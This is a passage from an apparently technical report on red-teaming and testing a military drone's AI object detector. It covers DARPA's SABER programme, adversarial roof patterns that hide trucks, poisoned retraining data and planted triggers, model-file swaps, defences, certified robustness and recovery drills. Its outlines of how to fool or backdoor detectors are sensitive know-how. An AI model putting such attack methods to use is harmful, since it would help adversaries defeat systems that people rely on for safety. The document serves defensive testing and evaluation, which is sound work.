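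The result depends heavily on how much the team trusts the earlier evidence. Suppose the pattern hid a truck on 320 of 400 simulated passes and on 12 of 20 real ones. Counting every pass equally gives an estimate of 79 per cent, which the real flights barely affect. Treating 20 simulated passes as worth one real pass gives 70 per cent. The mathematics doesn't determine this ratio, so the team has to justify it by how well the simulation predicted earlier flights, and show how the estimate would change with a different ratio.

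### Measuring harm to the mission

A commander who sends the example drone to watch a road wants the ground unit to avoid enemy trucks. The most direct measure is how often the unit takes a road with trucks on it, with and without the attack. Each mission gives only one result, so to detect a fall in mission success from 90 to 70 per cent, the team would need 62 missions with the attack and 62 without. At six hours each, that is 744 hours of flying.

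Testers need fewer missions when they use measures that vary by degree, because each mission then gives more information than a pass or fail would. Such measures include the share of trucks that appear in the report, the error in their positions and the delay before the unit hears about them. Testers can measure these in flight, then use planners or a simulation to work out how often such reports would send the unit down the wrong road.

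A large number of decoys, for instance, might delay the report by 20 minutes without removing any trucks from it. A team that counted only missing trucks would conclude that the attack had failed.

### SABER, an attempt to build an AI red team

A red team plays the enemy in a test. The Pentagon has long used red teams for ordinary cyber testing, but in March 2025 it had no such team for AI on the battlefield, according to *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (Bastian, 2025). DARPA's SABER programme, run by Army lieutenant colonel Nathaniel Bastian, is meant to create one and to develop procedures that other teams can copy.

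In earlier related trials in late 2023, scientists from the United States, Britain and Australia subjected robotic ground vehicles to electronic attack, according to Nextgov's *US and allies test robotic vehicles in electronic warfare environments* (2024). SABER is broader because it combines physical, cyber and electronic attacks.

Under the plan, companies build attack tools, a government red team uses them, and other research teams supply the vehicles and drones. The first exercise targets self-driving ground vehicles on rough terrain, and the second targets rotary-wing drones on reconnaissance and strike missions. Each exercise lasts nine months and includes four week-long experiments. The red team uses only existing tools in the first experiment, to set a baseline, and adds the new tools in the other three.

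DARPA gives the red team no passwords, model weights or pre-installed backdoors. The team may attack any part of the path from the surroundings to the finished model, including a working copy of the system that retrains the model. DARPA will also vary how much the team knows about its target, according to DARPA's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2025). This should show how much each piece of information would help an enemy, which few published experiments on complete systems have measured.

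The rules exclude attacks that bypass the AI. For example, the team may change a model's weights so that a vehicle steers badly, but it may not take over the steering directly. This keeps the experiment focused on what nobody has tested, though a real enemy would choose whichever attack was easier. The programme also excludes generative AI, so it won't help much with testing the brigade's assistant.

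DARPA measures harm by what happens to the mission. For the ground vehicle, the main measure is average speed, and for the drone it is the rate of successful missions. The agency combines harm with the time and money an attack takes:

$$R=\frac{1}{\theta_P P+\theta_T T+\theta_C C}$$

$P$ is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance, so a lower value means more damage. $T$ and $C$ are the time and cost of the attack, scaled between 0 and 1. The weights $\theta$ set the importance of each. DARPA wants $R$, the red team's effectiveness, to rise 40 per cent above the baseline by the last experiment of each exercise.

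Including time and cost is sensible, since an attack that takes a year to prepare may be useless in a war. But a single score can hide what has improved. In these invented results, all three weights are one-third:

| Experiment | $P$ | $T$ | $C$ | $R$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 1.43 |
| More damaging attack | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 2.00 |
| Faster, cheaper attack | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 2.00 |

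Both later attacks meet the 40 per cent target. One slows a vehicle from 20 kilometres an hour to 4, while the other slows it only to 16, the same as in the baseline. Anyone deciding whether to send the vehicle into battle needs to see the three components separately.

The plan also has only one red team, although DARPA wants to find out whether a red team with the new tools does better than one without them. By the ninth month, that team will have learned about the same system in three earlier experiments, so if it does better, some of the improvement may come from practice. Adding a second team that kept to the old tools would separate the effect of the tools from that of practice, but at considerable expense.

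Bastian also argues that lessons from the two exercises should apply to new systems because the ground vehicle and the drone differ so much in viewpoint, lighting, sensors, movement and the directions from which the red team can attack. An attack that works on both is more likely to work on other systems. But if an attack works on only one, the exercises won't show which of the five differences was responsible.

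DARPA had published no SABER results by early December 2026, which is unsurprising given the timing of the contracts. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *BAE Systems to help defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* (2026) reports a $3.9 million contract for the defence company BAE Systems, which SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) dates to 1 February 2026. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract for physical attacks and field tests. If the 24-month schedule began with BAE's contract, the ground-vehicle exercise would run until about February 2027 and the drone exercise until late 2027.

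Until results appear, the public record lacks the field evidence that DARPA wanted. DARPA's *SABER* page describes attacks on AI as not yet practically demonstrated in operational settings. Outdoor trials such as Woo and Lee's partly fill this gap, but they tested a detector on video of parked cars, not a complete military system with a crew.

### Ranges, tools and people

According to Bastian, the Pentagon in early 2025 had no test ground where a team could combine physical, digital and cyber attacks on AI, no adequate tools for such attacks, and no guidelines for certifying the teams. The usual free toolkits only attack a model on a computer. Bastian said in SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* that earlier work had been "overly focused on the model".

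DOT&E, the operational test office, has similar complaints about ranges. It wants permanent test areas for unmanned systems, with dedicated radio frequencies and instruments that record the effect on the mission. It also wants more replicas of enemy air-defence vehicles, with realistic coatings, camouflage and decoys. Testers of the example drone could use such replicas too, because a detector may react differently to the same pattern on a real military truck and on a hired lorry.

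Range time is short, so the team should finish the digital search and the tests on the drone's computer, which need no range, before its booking starts. It should then arrive with two or three patterns instead of 20. At ten passes an hour, the 128 passes of the factorial design take about 13 hours for each pattern. A random pattern of the same size, used as a control, would take about another 13 hours, so a one-week booking might cover two computed patterns and one control, with a day left for bad weather.

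Skilled staff may be harder to find than ranges. DOT&E wants more cyber red teams and more staff who can analyse the large amounts of data from AI systems. It also plans to study which skills the department lost in the recent staff cuts. Its list of missing expertise for cyber test teams includes using AI to attack and defend networks, but not attacking trained models, so a team could hire for every skill on the list and still have nobody who could design the roof pattern.

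SABER draws on national laboratories, university research centres and companies, which is probably the quickest way to assemble such a team. Smaller programmes could borrow the same specialists for the few weeks it takes to design the attacks, while their own staff fly the drone and count the trucks. The specialists should leave behind working attack software so that staff can use it after each retraining.

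## Checking fixes, recovery and retrained models

Once testers have shown that a roof pattern hides trucks from the example drone's detector, the contractor will change the training data, a filter, a threshold or the crew's instructions. The testers then repeat the attack and look for new weaknesses, as in any test-fix-test cycle. After retraining, looking for new weaknesses takes much longer than repeating the old attack.

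### Six abilities, applied to a detector

For the example drone's detector, the six abilities that the Department of War wants developmental tests to cover could mean the following:

| Ability | What it means for the detector | What to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent | It still marks trucks that carry a pattern | Miss rate with and without the attack |
| Detect | The crew or a monitoring program notices missing boxes | Time to notice, and false alarms per flight |
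| Determine the cause | Analysts can tell paint from haze, a bad update or an altered file | Share of staged faults identified correctly |
| Report | Someone who can act receives the frames, model version and settings | Whether an engineer can reproduce the failure from the report |
| Enable mitigation | The crew can change to raw video or infrared in flight | Time to change, and trucks found afterwards |
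| Recover | A trusted model is running again and copes with the same attack | Time to resume, and miss rate after resuming |

The alarm may go to a program instead of a person. That suits a drone that has lost its radio link, since onboard software could receive the alarm and switch to other sensors by itself.

Finding the cause is the hardest of the six. An intruder in ordinary software often leaves traces such as a strange file or a login at an odd hour. But when the detector misses a truck, the log looks the same whether the cause was paint, a poisoned update, a raised threshold or mist. Kapusta and colleagues list this opacity among the special problems of AI because it makes failures harder to diagnose.

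Analysts can still narrow down the cause if they have the frames. They first run the frames through a verified copy of the drone's software and model. If the missing boxes appear, something on the aircraft had changed. If they don't, the analysts paint over the truck's roof in the frames with a plain colour. If the model then draws a box around the truck, the roof probably hid it. They also try a detector trained on separate pictures, as in the checks for backdoors. These tests don't show whether someone planted the weakness or it arose by accident. They may not work at all if the drone keeps only heavily compressed video, which can blur the details of a pattern.

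Testers can measure how well analysts diagnose the cause of a failure by staging 20 failures, five each from paint, a planted trigger, an altered setting and bad weather, and giving them the recordings without saying which is which. Guessing would get about five right. If the analysts identify all five altered settings but confuse paint with triggers, they can diagnose an intrusion but not a weakness in the model.

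### Defences, and what they cost

In adversarial training, the program computes a new attack on the current model at every step and adjusts the parameters to withstand it:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\Big[\max_{\delta}\;L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

The inner maximum is the evasion attack, with the same limit on the change $\delta$ to each pixel. The outer minimum is ordinary training, averaged over pictures $x$ and correct answers $y$.

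Adversarial training helps, but it makes the model worse at its normal job. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 adversarially trained image classifiers with ordinary ones. Thirty of the adversarially trained models classified pictures from ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They averaged 73.1 per cent accuracy on normal pictures and 46.7 per cent on attacked ones, in which each colour value could change by up to 4 levels out of 255. Their accuracy on normal pictures was 8.5 percentage points below that of the same architectures without adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, a much easier set of tiny pictures, the most robust model scored 93.6 per cent on normal pictures and 75.3 per cent under attack.

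Developers tend to report higher robustness than independent testers find. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports that researchers re-tested more than 50 defended models with a standard set of four attacks and often found them over 10 percentage points less robust than claimed.

These results concern faint changes across a whole picture, so they don't predict how well a detector will work on a painted roof. Training against patches is also harder for detectors than for classifiers. A patch can appear in so many places that computing a new one at every training step is impractical, according to *IPG* (2025). A contractor may therefore train on a fixed collection of patterns, and testers should attack the retrained detector with a pattern outside that collection.

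Testers should also ask for a twin of the detector, trained on the same data without the attacked pictures. Suppose the twin misses 6 per cent of bare trucks and 65 per cent of painted ones, while the hardened detector misses 9 and 38 per cent. If a share $q$ of the enemy's trucks carry the pattern, hardening pays off when

$$0.27\,q>0.03\,(1-q)$$

which means when more than 10 per cent of trucks are painted. But the enemy decides how many to paint. A programme that expects no patterns today may still prefer the hardened detector, because it limits how much the enemy can gain by starting.

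Input checks search an image for suspicious regions and blank them out before the image reaches the detector. In Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, patches worn by people cut the average precision of 11 detectors to 30.7 per cent. The best defence raised it to 76.5 per cent on average, but only to 55.8 per cent in its worst case. The defence that located patches most accurately did almost as well on average but fell to 46.9 per cent in its worst case. Testers should therefore count the objects the detector finds after the check has run, rather than the patches the check finds.

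One of the better defences took about 30 seconds per picture, during which the example drone would fly 600 metres. Adaptive attacks got past many of the defences. In trials with printed patches at up to 9 metres, the defences did worst when the patch was within 30 degrees of facing the camera, which is roughly how a drone overhead sees a flat roof. Testers need to run any such defence on the drone's own processor. They also need to try it on trucks with ordinary markings and no patch, to see how often it blanks out something harmless.

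For multiple sensors, testers repeat the comparison with each sensor switched off whenever the contractor changes the fusion program.

The remaining two defences are for the times when the model fails, as it sometimes will. One is ordinary code that limits what the model's output can trigger. For instance, when the drone reports no trucks, the code could stop the map from showing the road as clear until someone confirms it on the video. To test this, testers take the model's place, as they did with the brigade's assistant. They feed the rest of the system a report of no vehicles, then 500 false vehicles, then real vehicles a kilometre out of place, and watch what it does. The test takes about a day and needs no machine-learning expertise.

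A fallback mode does the detector's job with a simpler method. For example, the drone could compare successive frames and mark whatever moves. This method has no trained weights to attack, but it misses parked trucks and wrongly marks moving tractors. Testers should run the fallback under the attack that made it necessary, and check whether an enemy can trigger it on purpose. If a few bright tarpaulins are enough to trigger it, the enemy can keep the detector switched off for the whole mission.

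### What a certificate covers

When a supplier calls a model "certified robust", it usually means that someone has proved that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer for a given picture. The most widely used method for large models is randomised smoothing. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved its standard guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*.

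The program makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. A small change by an attacker gets lost in the much larger noise. With two classes, the answer can't change as long as the attacker's change is smaller than

$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

Here $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, on a scale where black is 0 and full brightness is 1. The share of noisy copies that get the most common answer is $p$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. For noise of 0.25 and a share of 0.9,

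$$R=0.25\times1.28\approx0.32$$

The radius $R$ is a distance: square the change to every colour value, add up the squares and take the square root. Now suppose an attacker changes 1 per cent of the pixels in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels, each colour value by 0.5. That affects about 502 pixels with three values each, so the distance is

$$\sqrt{502\times3\times0.5^2}\approx19$$

This is about 60 times the certified radius, so the certificate doesn't cover such a patch, and the attack could succeed or fail. Stronger noise wouldn't solve the problem, because at the same share of 0.9, a radius of 19 would need noise about 15 times as strong as the difference between black and white, which would hide any truck in the image.

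Certified results have improved within these limits. Cohen and colleagues' classifier was correct and certified at a radius of 0.5 on 49 per cent of ImageNet pictures. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift*, reached 74 per cent by cleaning up the noisy copies before classifying them. At a radius of 3 they reached 29 per cent, and accuracy on normal pictures fell from 79 to 68 per cent. They used only 100 test pictures, so each figure could be off by nearly ten points.

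Each certificate also used 10,000 noisy copies. At 30 milliseconds a copy, the drone's computer would need five minutes per frame, even without the cleaning step. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) calls this slowness the method's main weakness.

Other certificates are made for patches. The program covers part of the picture with a block, moves the block around, and checks whether the answer stays the same. At least one position must hide the whole patch, so if all the answers agree, no patch of that size can be controlling them. Until recently, such programs couldn't certify a picture that already contained a working patch. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) did this by combining up to four blocks, and certified the correct answer for 35.1 per cent of patched ImageNet pictures.

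Their patches were 16 pixels wide, about 0.5 per cent of the picture. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) notes that researchers more often use 32 pixels, or 2 per cent. Covering an area of either size would do little against a painted roof. From 300 metres, the roof is 125 pixels wide and makes up most of what the drone can see of the truck, so a block large enough to hide the pattern would also hide the truck.

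### Testing recovery in flight

The Department of Defense's survivability manual counts recovery both during a mission and after it, and includes adapting to the attack in future. For the example drone, testers can time the part that happens in flight. An hour into a six-hour watch, they replace the model file without telling the crew. The drone carries a trusted copy. These times are invented:

| Step | Minutes |
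|---|---|
| Notice that trucks are missing | 23 |
| Change to raw video | 2 |
| Reload the trusted model and check its hash | 15 |
| Try it on a known scene and resume normal work | 10 |

Suppose the crew reports 98 per cent of trucks when everything works, 35 per cent while it relies on the faulty boxes and 90 per cent on raw video. The fault then causes the crew to miss about eight times as many trucks in the 25 minutes before it switches to raw video as in the 25 minutes after. A better alarm would therefore help more than a faster reload. The testers should also keep the access they used to replace the file, because an intruder could replace it again if nobody has shut them out.

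On another flight, the testers leave the file alone and send out painted trucks. The crew notices, changes to raw video and reloads the model in the same times as before. The hash is correct, and the detector finds every truck in the known scene because those trucks are unpainted. The crew goes back to relying on the boxes, but the trusted model has the same weakness as the one it replaced. In the five hours from the start of the attack to the end of the watch, the crew reports 40 per cent of the painted trucks. It followed the recovery procedure correctly, but would have reported 85 per cent if it had stayed on raw video.

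A recovery test should therefore end by repeating the attack that started it. The crew also needs a rule for when to stay on raw video. Testers should check how well people keep up the work of watching it for hours, since 90 per cent may be too optimistic by the end.

Going back to an older version of the model can help if the weakness arose after that version was trained. The Department of Defense's tailoring guide notes that containers, which package a program with everything it needs to run, make it possible to restore an earlier model. Suppose the programme has kept three versions. A trigger planted in the latest update hides 95 per cent of marked trucks from version 3, but only 7 per cent from versions 1 and 2. The roof pattern hides at least 60 per cent from all three. Returning to version 2 would therefore deal with the trigger but not the roof pattern. It would also discard anything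 only version 3 had learned, such as how trucks look under cloud. If a backdoor had instead come with the borrowed public weights, all three versions might contain it.

Whenever testers find an effective attack, they can run it against every stored version of the model and record which versions withstand it, so that nobody has to work this out during a mission.

### Retraining is missing from the manual's list

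The Department of War's manual lists eleven kinds of change that call for reassessing cyber risk. Four concern how a system could be attacked: better enemy capabilities, new vulnerabilities, new ways into the system and new attack techniques. The other seven are software releases, changes to the architecture, upgrades, new or altered components, new technology, changes in connected systems and supply chains, and changes to the mission.

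Retraining isn't on the list. A tester can reasonably call a retrained model an altered component, but a contractor could reply that the program is identical and only a data file has changed. The tailoring guide partly supports the contractor. It says that adding a model to an approved system will typically not require a new authorisation, although the authorising official has the final say. But it also tells programmes to decide before fielding what conditions will call for retraining. Kapusta and colleagues are clearer. They name retraining as a common modification that programmes must manage, and want systems reassessed at regular intervals and after major changes.

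The manual should have a twelfth entry, such as "retraining a model, or changing its parameters, training data or the form in which it runs". Until it does, a working group can write the following into its test plan:

| Update | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| Security patch to the computer, same model | Conventional tests; recorded frames through the whole drone, compared with the old boxes |
| New threshold or preprocessing | Recorded frames; false alarms; the best known patterns |
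| Same model compressed again or moved to a new chip | Comparison with the original in each lighting condition; timing; patterns and trigger search on the converted file |
| Retraining on more data from the same sources | Tracing and relabelling of the new data; accuracy on unused flights; trigger search; a newly computed pattern, on pictures and on the range |
| New data supplier or new vehicle types | All the tests for retraining, plus a check of the supplier and flights over the new vehicles |
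| New architecture or borrowed weights | Everything, including model theft and tests with a crew |
| New camera or infrared sensor | Attacks on the sensor's measurements; printed patterns; fusion tests; range flights |
| No update, but a new attack becomes known | That attack on the current model and every stored version |

The tailoring guide also calls for testing the model again after administrators apply security patches to the infrastructure it runs on. A new version of a graphics library could change how the drone scales its frames.

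An overall score is a poor way to compare two versions. In the retraining example at the start, the new version found 16 vehicles that the old one had missed, and missed 11 that the old one had found. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 11 would occur about 44 per cent of the time, so the test is no evidence of an improvement. The 11 new misses are worth examining, because if nine of them are fuel tankers, the update has created a weakness that an enemy could use.

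### How long to hold back an update

Testing holds back good updates as well as faulty ones. Suppose an enemy is already painting its trucks, and a retrained detector cuts the miss rate on them from 65 to 30 per cent in tests on images. If the update has to wait five weeks for a test range, crews will fly with the worse detector until then. Kapusta and colleagues treat speed and rigour as equally necessary, and expect to gain most of the speed by making requirements clear and consistent. Agreeing the pass marks beforehand would help here, because nobody would have to negotiate them while the update waits.

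Most of the repeated tests can also be quick. The Department of War already wants programmes to keep a digital twin, a laboratory with the real hardware or another test asset throughout a system's life. Testers can use one of these to run recorded frames overnight, and a search for new patterns might take two days. Range tests are slower, because 60 passes over painted trucks take six hours of flying and testers must also wait for a slot and suitable weather.

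An urgent update could therefore go to crews after the laboratory tests, with range flights to follow by a fixed date. This makes sense only if the update closes a serious weakness, the old model stays on board, and the crew knows which version it is using. A routine update that lowers the ordinary miss rate from 6 to 5 per cent can wait until the range flights are done.

The checks on the new training data should never be postponed, however urgent the update. An enemy that paints its trucks to evade the detector causes the emergency and also supplies the video on which the contractor will retrain. Labellers in a hurry could leave some of those trucks without bounding boxes and so poison the new detector.

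### What to look for before accepting a system

At acceptance, the government's test team recommends whether to take a product with vulnerabilities that threaten the mission or return it to the developer. The programme manager decides. The Department of War's list of report contents covers the configuration tested, departures from the plan, evidence that attacks worked, their effect on the mission, and how the system prevented, mitigated and recovered from them. For an AI component, a decision-maker needs more detail:

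| The report should contain | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| The hash of the tested model and its settings, matching the version to be fielded | Results for "the detector", or for a version since retrained |
| What each attacker knew, and how long they worked | Only random noise or ready-made attacks |
| The number of independent trials, with normal results and a random pattern for comparison | A percentage based on thousands of video frames |
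| Trucks missing from the crew's report | Only confidence scores, or accuracy on stored pictures |
| The cost of each defence, measured against an undefended twin | "Certified" or "robust" without the size of change covered |
| For each fix, the old attack repeated and a new one attempted | A fault closed because the contractor retrained the model |
| Recovery times, and the same attack repeated afterwards | Recovery judged by a matching hash |
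| What testers could not examine, such as weights, training data or servers | No limitations listed |
| Which tests follow each kind of update, and who may approve a release | No mention of retraining |

One warning sign is a reason to ask for more information. A report with several can't support a decision to accept, even if all its results are good.

When developers can't remove a vulnerability, the manual calls for testers to identify signs of an attack, so that operators and defenders can work around it. The decision-maker can then accept the system for a narrower use. The example drone's crew reported 78 per cent of painted trucks, but the drone's detector alone missed 65 per cent of them. A commander could reasonably use the drone to find trucks, but not to declare a road clear. That restriction belongs in the crew's instructions and, where possible, in the software, because the crew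 will probably never read the test report.
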